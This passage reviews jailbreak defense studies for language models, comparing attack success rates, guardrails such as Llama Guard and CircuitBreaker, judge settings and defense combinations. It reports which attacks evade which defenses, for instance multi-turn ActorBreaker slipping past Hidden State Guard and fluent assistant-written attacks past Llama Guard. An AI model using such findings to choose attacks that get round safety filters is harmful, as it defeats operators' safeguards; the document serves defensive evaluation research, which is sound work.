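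| Perplexity filter | 34.9% | 0.7% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| GradSafe | 36.8% | 9.5% | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| RPO | 41.2% | 17.7% | −7.2 | +2.8 |

The output filter has the lowest ASR, although the team wrote it as a baseline and it does little more than replace any answer containing a phrase from a forbidden list with a refusal. PrimeGuard, which handles a request according to its apparent intent and risk, protects almost as well and does far less damage. Back-translation, which reconstructs the request from the model's answer, rarely causes refusals but makes the model much worse at following instructions, so a test of over-refusal alone would miss most of the damage.

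RPO, which appends an optimized safety text, increased harmful answers overall. It stopped them on about 14.5% of requests but caused new ones on 17.7%. It lowered GPTFuzzer's success rate by 36 points but raised those of four other attacks, including GCG and ReNeLLM, by 15 to 26 points. Even on requests with no attack, it turned 19.5% of the answers from safe to harmful.

RPO's measured effect also depends on the judge. RPO had no clear effect when scored by the HarmBench judge and showed a small improvement when scored by phrase matching. Some borderline answers would probably flip after any change to the prompt, so a useful control would be to append a neutral sentence as long as the RPO suffix and count how many flip.

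The perplexity filter's result isn't comparable with those in the grids, because PromptSecurity's version measures how improbable the answer is, while the usual filter measures this for the request.

### One attack can decide a category's rank

Hong and colleagues also tested whether any type of attack is consistently the strongest. On the defended interface models, attacks that disguise or encode the request led the other categories by 2.3 points, but without CodeChameleon, one of the five attacks in that category, they trailed by 1.7. On the defended downloaded models, attacks that use a language model to search for a prompt led by 3.9 points but trailed by 2.0 without GPTFuzzer.

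With about five attacks in a category, one strong attack can make the category rank first. Individual attacks differ far more than the category averages do. Fang and colleagues found that one model's attack success rate could range from 0% to 94% across attacks, even with the same requests, judge and procedure.

### The assistant model and PandaGuard's single choice

Hong and colleagues ran one attack, ABJAttack, on Qwen3-8B with four different assistants to measure how much the choice of assistant matters. In this attack, the assistant writes a role description based on the request.

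| Assistant | Assistant refused | ASR, main judge | ASR, HarmBench judge with original request | ASR, HarmBench judge with attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 61% | 18% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 44% | 10% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 42% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 27% | 3% | 83% |

Changing only the assistant moved the ASR by 34 points. Vicuna-13B, the oldest and least capable of the four, had the highest ASR, partly because it never refused to help. Refusals account for only part of the gap, since GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 reached only about 50% even on the requests they accepted.

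The assistants also succeeded on different requests. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same attack success rate, but only 18 requests succeeded with both. At least one of the four assistants succeeded on 88 of the 100 requests, though four tries with the same assistant would probably also succeed on more requests than one try.

In *Bag of Tricks*, a more capable assistant did help the attack that keeps rewriting the request. The attack succeeded 8% of the time when Vicuna-13B was the assistant, 16% with GPT-3.5 and 30% with GPT-4. It succeeded only 2% of the time with Llama 2 13B, which has strong safety training. Rewriting a prompt in response to feedback may take more skill than writing a role description.

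Xu and colleagues found the largest effect when they combined settings. They tested PAIR against Vicuna-13B with a safety reminder. PAIR succeeded on 18% of AdvBench requests when it used Vicuna-13B as its assistant and 60 queries, and on 80% when it used GPT-4 and 100 queries. Raising the number of queries from 20 to 60 had added only 2 percentage points, so most of the increase probably came from GPT-4.

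PandaBench's single assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, keeps its runs comparable, but these results suggest that PAIR and TAP may be considerably stronger than their scores there.

This also affects how defenses rank. PAIR's success rate in PandaBench averaged only 8% without any defense, which left almost no room for defenses to differ against it, so one that fails against fluent attacks could still rank high. The PromptSecurity experiments have a similar weakness, because most use GPT-4o mini as the assistant. Attacks that needed an assistant averaged 9.4% on the defended interface models, compared with 14.6% for those that didn't. A more willing assistant might have narrowed that gap.

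The most capable model isn't necessarily the right assistant for repeating the test, since it may refuse to help, as GPT-5.2 did. The tester should also record how often the assistant refuses, because its refusals aren't evidence about the target model or its defense.

### The text that the judge receives

The two right-hand columns of the table above come from the same judge and the same saved answers. The HarmBench judge takes a description of the harmful behavior and an answer, and classifies whether the answer fits the description. When Hong and colleagues gave it the original request as the description, it accepted 3% to 18% of the answers. When they gave it the full attack prompt instead, it accepted 83% to 94%.

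ABJAttack changes the task, so an answer can follow the attack prompt without fulfilling the original request. The attack prompt may also make a harmless answer look harmful by association. The HarmBench team designed its judge to receive the original request, but this can also fail, since the judge rejected many answers that GPT-4.1 mini labeled harmful. Without human labels, we can't tell which of the three scores is most accurate.

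The prompt given to the judge also affects how the assistants rank. Vicuna-13B ranks first of the four when the judge receives the original request and third when it receives the attack prompt. A paper that names its judge but not this input omits a setting that can change results by more than 70 points.

### Combining defenses under a fixed number of attempts

In their CASCADE framework, Luo and Han tested combinations drawn from 15 defenses against 19 attacks. Each attacker could send only one message and see only the model's output. They selected the combinations using JailbreakBench's 100 requests and the HarmBench judge.

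They also fixed the number of queries. All attacks of the same type received the same budget, from 5 queries for simple templates to 80 for attacks with an assistant model, and one success was enough. As a control, Luo and Han sent the plain requests equally often:

| Attempts with the plain request | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 4% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 7% |
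| 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% | 9% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 11% | 9% |

Repeating a plain request 80 times succeeded on Vicuna for 98% of requests, while the four attacks with the same budget, including TAP and GPTFuzzer, succeeded for 70% to 91%. Some of the successes from repetition may be judging errors, but comparing 80 tries of an attack with one try of the plain request would still credit the attack with successes that repetition alone could achieve.

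The control also shows that some templates are outdated. Three well-known role-play templates succeeded on 0% or 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than the plain requests did. Much of paraphrasing's lead in PandaBench comes from such templates, so that lead may matter little to anyone protecting a recent model.

Luo and Han chose their combinations in four steps.

1. They picked five attacks that worked well on undefended models.
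2. They measured how much each defense or combination lowered answer quality on AlpacaEval, and kept those that did the least damage.
3. They tested these against the five attacks on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, with the same query budgets as before.
4. They joined the best defenses from different stages and repeated both tests.

They measure protection as the average percentage by which a defense reduces each attack's success rate, so a drop from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% reduction.

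Classifiers did much better than added instructions. WildGuard, which can screen both requests and answers, gave a 79.9% reduction as a request filter, compared with 18.1% for Self-Reminder and 2.2% for RPO. Putting Self-Reminder before in-context defense gave a 21.9% reduction. Reversing the order increased the reduction to 30.5% but lowered answer quality more.

Combining two filters helped less than expected from their separate scores. Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's classifier, let through 46% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and GPT-OSS-safeguard, an open classifier from OpenAI, let through 30%. If their misses were unrelated, the pair would let through roughly 14%. The pair let through 18%, so the two filters probably tend to miss the same attacks.

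Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different needs:

| Priority | Before the model answers | After the model answers | ASR reduction | Answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard, then Self-Reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
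| Low memory use | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

They had selected these combinations partly for their scores on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, so a fair test needed other models and requests. The reductions ranged from 84.8% to 100% on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 HarmBench requests. The security combination remained the strongest on both models, but it was only 0.2 points ahead of the one chosen for answer quality on Gemini.

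The new test also showed over-refusal that AlpacaEval had not detected. The two larger combinations rejected 7% to 8% of XSTest's harmless questions, while the low-memory pair rejected 1.2%. But the pair lowered AlpacaEval scores the most on both models. A company would therefore choose the pair over a larger combination if it worried more about over-refusal than about the quality of ordinary answers.

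Luo and Han left out the most advanced commercial models because attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs, so the percentages apply to less protected models. A fixed list of attacks also can't show how well a defense will work once attackers adapt to it. Luo and Han acknowledge that because they chose the attacks using undefended models, they may have missed some that target particular defenses.

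## The guardrail and Security Cube studies: scoring defenses on several measures

A company choosing a defense needs to know how many attacks it stops, what it costs to run, and how it affects ordinary customers. PandaBench and PromptSecurity each measured the attack success rate (ASR) and some of the other factors. Two surveys from the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy propose fuller sets of measures and use them to test defenses. Both titles begin with "SoK," short for systematization of knowledge.

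Xunguang Wang, Zhenlan Ji and colleagues (2025) wrote the guardrail study, *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*. When they first posted it in June 2025, five of the six authors were at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and one was at Renmin University in Beijing. Lingnan University, also in Hong Kong, lists itself and the bank HSBC among the paper's funders. Feiyue Xu, Hongsheng Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced the Security Cube in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. Eleven of its 12 authors are at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in mainland China, and the other is at Microsoft.

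### How the guardrail study classifies defenses

A guardrail, in this study, is a defense outside the model that inspects the request, the answer or the model's internal signals, and then allows or blocks the exchange. This leaves out Self-Reminder, which only adds an instruction, and most defenses that retrain the model. The team sorted 45 guardrails by six properties:

| Property | Possible values |
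|---|---|
| When it acts | Before, during or after the model's answer |
| How it decides | Fixed rules, a classifier or statistical test, or a language model |
| How much it reads at once | Single tokens, a whole message or a whole conversation |
| Whether it alters the request | Static (only inspects it) or dynamic (changes it to disrupt an attack) |
| Access it needs | Black-box or white-box |
| Whether it explains its decision | Yes or no |

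The categories of defense are no more consistent here than in the toolkits. Both studies class SmoothLLM as a defense that acts after the model answers, the third category it has been given in this literature. The guardrail team also includes circuit breaking, which the Security Cube team classes as further training.

A guardrail that reads the request can block it before the model does any work, while one that reads the answer has to wait for the model to generate it. Guardrails that act during generation generally need white-box access. The guardrail team expected guardrails built on language models to catch a wide range of attacks but to need much more computing power than those built on rules or classifiers.

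### Security, efficiency and utility

The team measures security by the ASR of the whole system and by the pass rate, the share of attacks that the guardrail fails to block. Suppose a filter blocks 70 of 100 altered requests, and the model refuses 20 of the 30 that get through and answers the other 10 harmfully. The pass rate is 30% and the ASR is 10%. A well-trained model can therefore make a poor filter look good if a tester reports only the ASR.

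Efficiency covers the delay and the graphics processor memory that a guardrail adds. The delay is the response time with the guardrail minus the time without it, so it depends on the traffic. A filter that blocks many requests early could have a negative delay, because the model never generates those answers.

The team measured utility by the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks. They used 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 requests from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. With 1,000 requests, a rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. This measure suits a filter that either blocks an exchange or leaves it unchanged, but like other tests of over-refusal, it doesn't measure answer quality.

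The test included nine attacks on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B. Six, including GCG, AutoDAN and TAP, started from JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. The other three were a set of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from real users, a multilingual attack with 315 prompts and a multi-turn attack with 600.

### What the Security Cube measures

Security Cube scores attacks, defenses and judges separately. The paper's summary lists 13 attacks scored on seven measures, five defenses on three, and four judges on four. However, the experiments cover seven judges, and the framework defines only three measures for judges. The study uses 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.

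The attack measures are success rate, stability, two measures of transfer to other models, concentration, token use, and how far successful prompts differ from failed ones inside the model. Success rate alone is an incomplete description because attacks can differ greatly on the other measures. On Llama 3 8B, LLM-Adaptive (which AISafetyLab calls SAA) succeeded on 97% of requests but used about 444,000 tokens per attack. CodeAttacker, which disguises the request as a programming task, succeeded on 57.5% with about 900 tokens.

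Two of the new measures, concentration and stability, are easy to misread. Concentration runs from 0.1, for an attack that does equally well on all ten models, to 1, for an attack that works on only one. LLM-Adaptive scores 0.16, close to the bottom of the scale, even though it succeeded on at least 91% of requests to six models and at most 5% of requests to the other four. Stability is a standard deviation, and most of the published values match the spread of ten yes-or-no results. An attack that always fails therefore gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds.

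The results for undefended models also complicate the team's conclusion that recent models are much more robust. The average ASR was 16.8% for o1-mini, but 61.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 61.8% for Qwen3-235B. Those last two rates are about the same as the 61.9% for Mistral 7B, a much older and smaller model.

To find out whether newer models do well only because they trained on HarmBench, the team trained two older models on it. The older models' average ASR fell by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26.1 on new requests, so the training made them safer in general. They still had a higher average ASR than o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

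### Three measures for a defense

The defense success rate is the share of previously successful attacks that the defense stops:

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

Here *α* is the ASR without the defense and *α<sub>d</sub>* is the ASR with it. Luo and Han measured protection the same way. The defense success rate becomes coarse when few attacks succeed without the defense. BON, an attack that tries many small textual changes, succeeded on 11% of requests to Llama 3 8B. That is 22 out of 200, so each success moves the rate by 4.5 percentage points.

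If a defense makes an attack more successful, *ν* should be negative. None of the 130 published scores is negative, but five are exactly 0. Those zeros may be genuine, or the team may have recorded negative results as 0, which would hide the kind of backfire that Hong and colleagues found.

The second measure, overhead, covers extra tokens, memory and delay. The third, utility preservation, is the change in accuracy on ordinary tasks, here logic, several kinds of mathematics, and questions about American football.

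The team tested five defenses on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Hidden State Guard classifies a request by the internal signals it produces in the model. CircuitBreaker retrains the model to break off its processing when it moves toward harmful content. The success rates below are averages over the 13 attacks, calculated from the published scores.

| Defense | Success, Mistral | Success, Llama | Mean of both | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra delay | Loss of accuracy |
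|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 90% | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s | Little or none |
| CircuitBreaker | 71% | 77% | 74% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 s | Small |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 63% | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s | Little or none |
| Self-Reminder | 31% | 91% | 61% | 87 | 0 | 1.4 s | Little or none |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 42% | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s | Clear |

Hidden State Guard scores best on success, CircuitBreaker scores best on overhead, and three defenses roughly tie on accuracy. CircuitBreaker's overhead scores of zero exclude the one-time retraining it requires, and only someone who can change the model can use it.

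Hidden State Guard stopped at least 96% of the successes of 11 attacks, but it did much worse against the other two, a multilingual attack and the multi-turn ActorBreaker. It stopped only 32% of ActorBreaker's successes on Mistral, leaving an attack success rate of about 52%. A determined attacker who knows this would use ActorBreaker, so the 90% average overstates the protection against them.

Self-Reminder's success rate is almost the same as Hidden State Guard's on Llama, but about a third as high on Mistral. The team suggests that a reminder can do little to protect a model with weak safety training, which is consistent with the *Bag of Tricks* results for Llama 2 and Vicuna.

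### Why there is often no single winner

One defense dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Nobody has a reason to choose a dominated defense if the measures cover everything that matters to them and the scores are reliable.

Suppose a company compares defenses by mean success rate and the three kinds of overhead, ignoring accuracy. CircuitBreaker then dominates Self-Reminder because it stops more attacks (74% against 61%), uses fewer tokens and adds less delay, and neither defense needs extra memory. CircuitBreaker also dominates Llama Guard and Aligner. It doesn't dominate Hidden State Guard, which has more overhead but stops more attacks, so the company has two candidates.

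If the company also cares about accuracy, CircuitBreaker no longer dominates Self-Reminder and Llama Guard, which both preserved accuracy slightly better. That leaves four candidates. Only Aligner is still ruled out, because Hidden State Guard stops more attacks with fewer tokens, less delay and less damage to the answers, while using the same amount of memory.

Except in the case of exact ties, adding a measure never shortens the list of undominated defenses, and it often lengthens it. Treating each attack as a separate measure would put even Aligner back on the list, because it stopped 65% of ActorBreaker's successes on Mistral, more than any other defense. The Security Cube team describes Aligner as weaker against multi-turn attacks, which holds on Llama, where it stopped only 2% of ActorBreaker's successes, but not on Mistral.

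Dominance also ignores the size of a difference. Llama Guard stays on the list despite using 15.3 GB of memory because of a tiny advantage in accuracy, which may be due to chance. Hidden State Guard leads Self-Reminder by one percentage point on Llama, but many companies would give that up to save 5.9 GB of memory.

In the guardrail study, which scored 13 guardrail settings on five measures, Prompt Guard did better than GradSafe on all five. A company that cares about those measures could drop GradSafe without deciding how much a second of delay is worth. To choose among the undominated defenses, it has to set limits or priorities. For example, if it limits delay to one second, only CircuitBreaker and Llama Guard remain, and if it also can't retrain its model, only Llama Guard does.

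### Llama Guard in the two studies

Both teams tested Llama Guard, but they describe its resource use differently. The guardrail team puts it in the language-model group, which their review describes as effective but resource-intensive. The Security Cube team lists it among the filters that stop attacks "early with minimal cost." Their measurements support that for delay, at 0.8 seconds, but Llama Guard used more memory than any other defense they tested.

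The team also cites Llama Guard as evidence that filtering requests works best, but CircuitBreaker stopped more attacks on both models. On Llama, Llama Guard stopped everything from LLM-Adaptive but nothing from PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo, two attacks in which an assistant model writes fluent prompts. On Mistral, it stopped only 25% of PAIR's successes and 31% of AutoDAN-Turbo's.

The two studies together can't establish whether Llama Guard is safe for ordinary customers, because they test it on different kinds of requests. The guardrail study includes harmless requests that look suspicious, which a filter might wrongly refuse. A filter is unlikely to refuse a calculus problem, so Llama Guard's near-perfect accuracy in the Security Cube is weak evidence about over-refusal. The same is true of Hidden State Guard, and its high success rate makes it more important to test it on suspicious-looking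 requests.

### What breadth costs

Testing five defenses against 13 attacks on two models, with 200 requests each, takes 26,000 attack attempts, some up to 20 turns long. Testing them on all ten Security Cube models would take 130,000. Broad studies therefore limit something, and both of these limited the number of target models in their defense tests. PandaBench is much stronger here, with 49 models.

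Security Cube also tests very few defenses for the conclusions drawn from it. The team sorts defenses into five types, but it tested none that act while the model writes and one from each of three other types. The conclusion that fixing answers after generation is inefficient rests on Aligner alone, which rewrites answers, and rewriting is slower than checking. In the TeleAI-Safety grid, defenses that check finished answers did best as a group.

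Testing more defenses can change a study's conclusions. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues compared 18 defenses on many harmful and harmless datasets. Performance varied considerably with the style of jailbreak, and simple baselines were competitive with many advanced defenses on unfamiliar attacks. A study that tests only one defense of each type is unlikely to find these results.

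Security Cube used GPT-4o as the main judge and Llama Guard as a check, and computer science undergraduates settled the disagreements. This is better than relying on one automated judge, but it meant that Llama Guard was both a defense being tested and part of the scoring.

In a separate test on 300 human-labeled answers, a multi-agent judge came within 0.34 percentage points of the human ASR, while Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points. Llama Guard was 47 times faster and used one-eighteenth of the tokens, which probably explains why the team didn't use the more accurate judge on its more than 48,000 attack attempts.

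The written definitions also leave unclear which prompt the judge should receive. The team says it should receive the original request, but their formula for the ASR uses the attack prompt instead. This choice made a large difference in the ABJAttack experiment.
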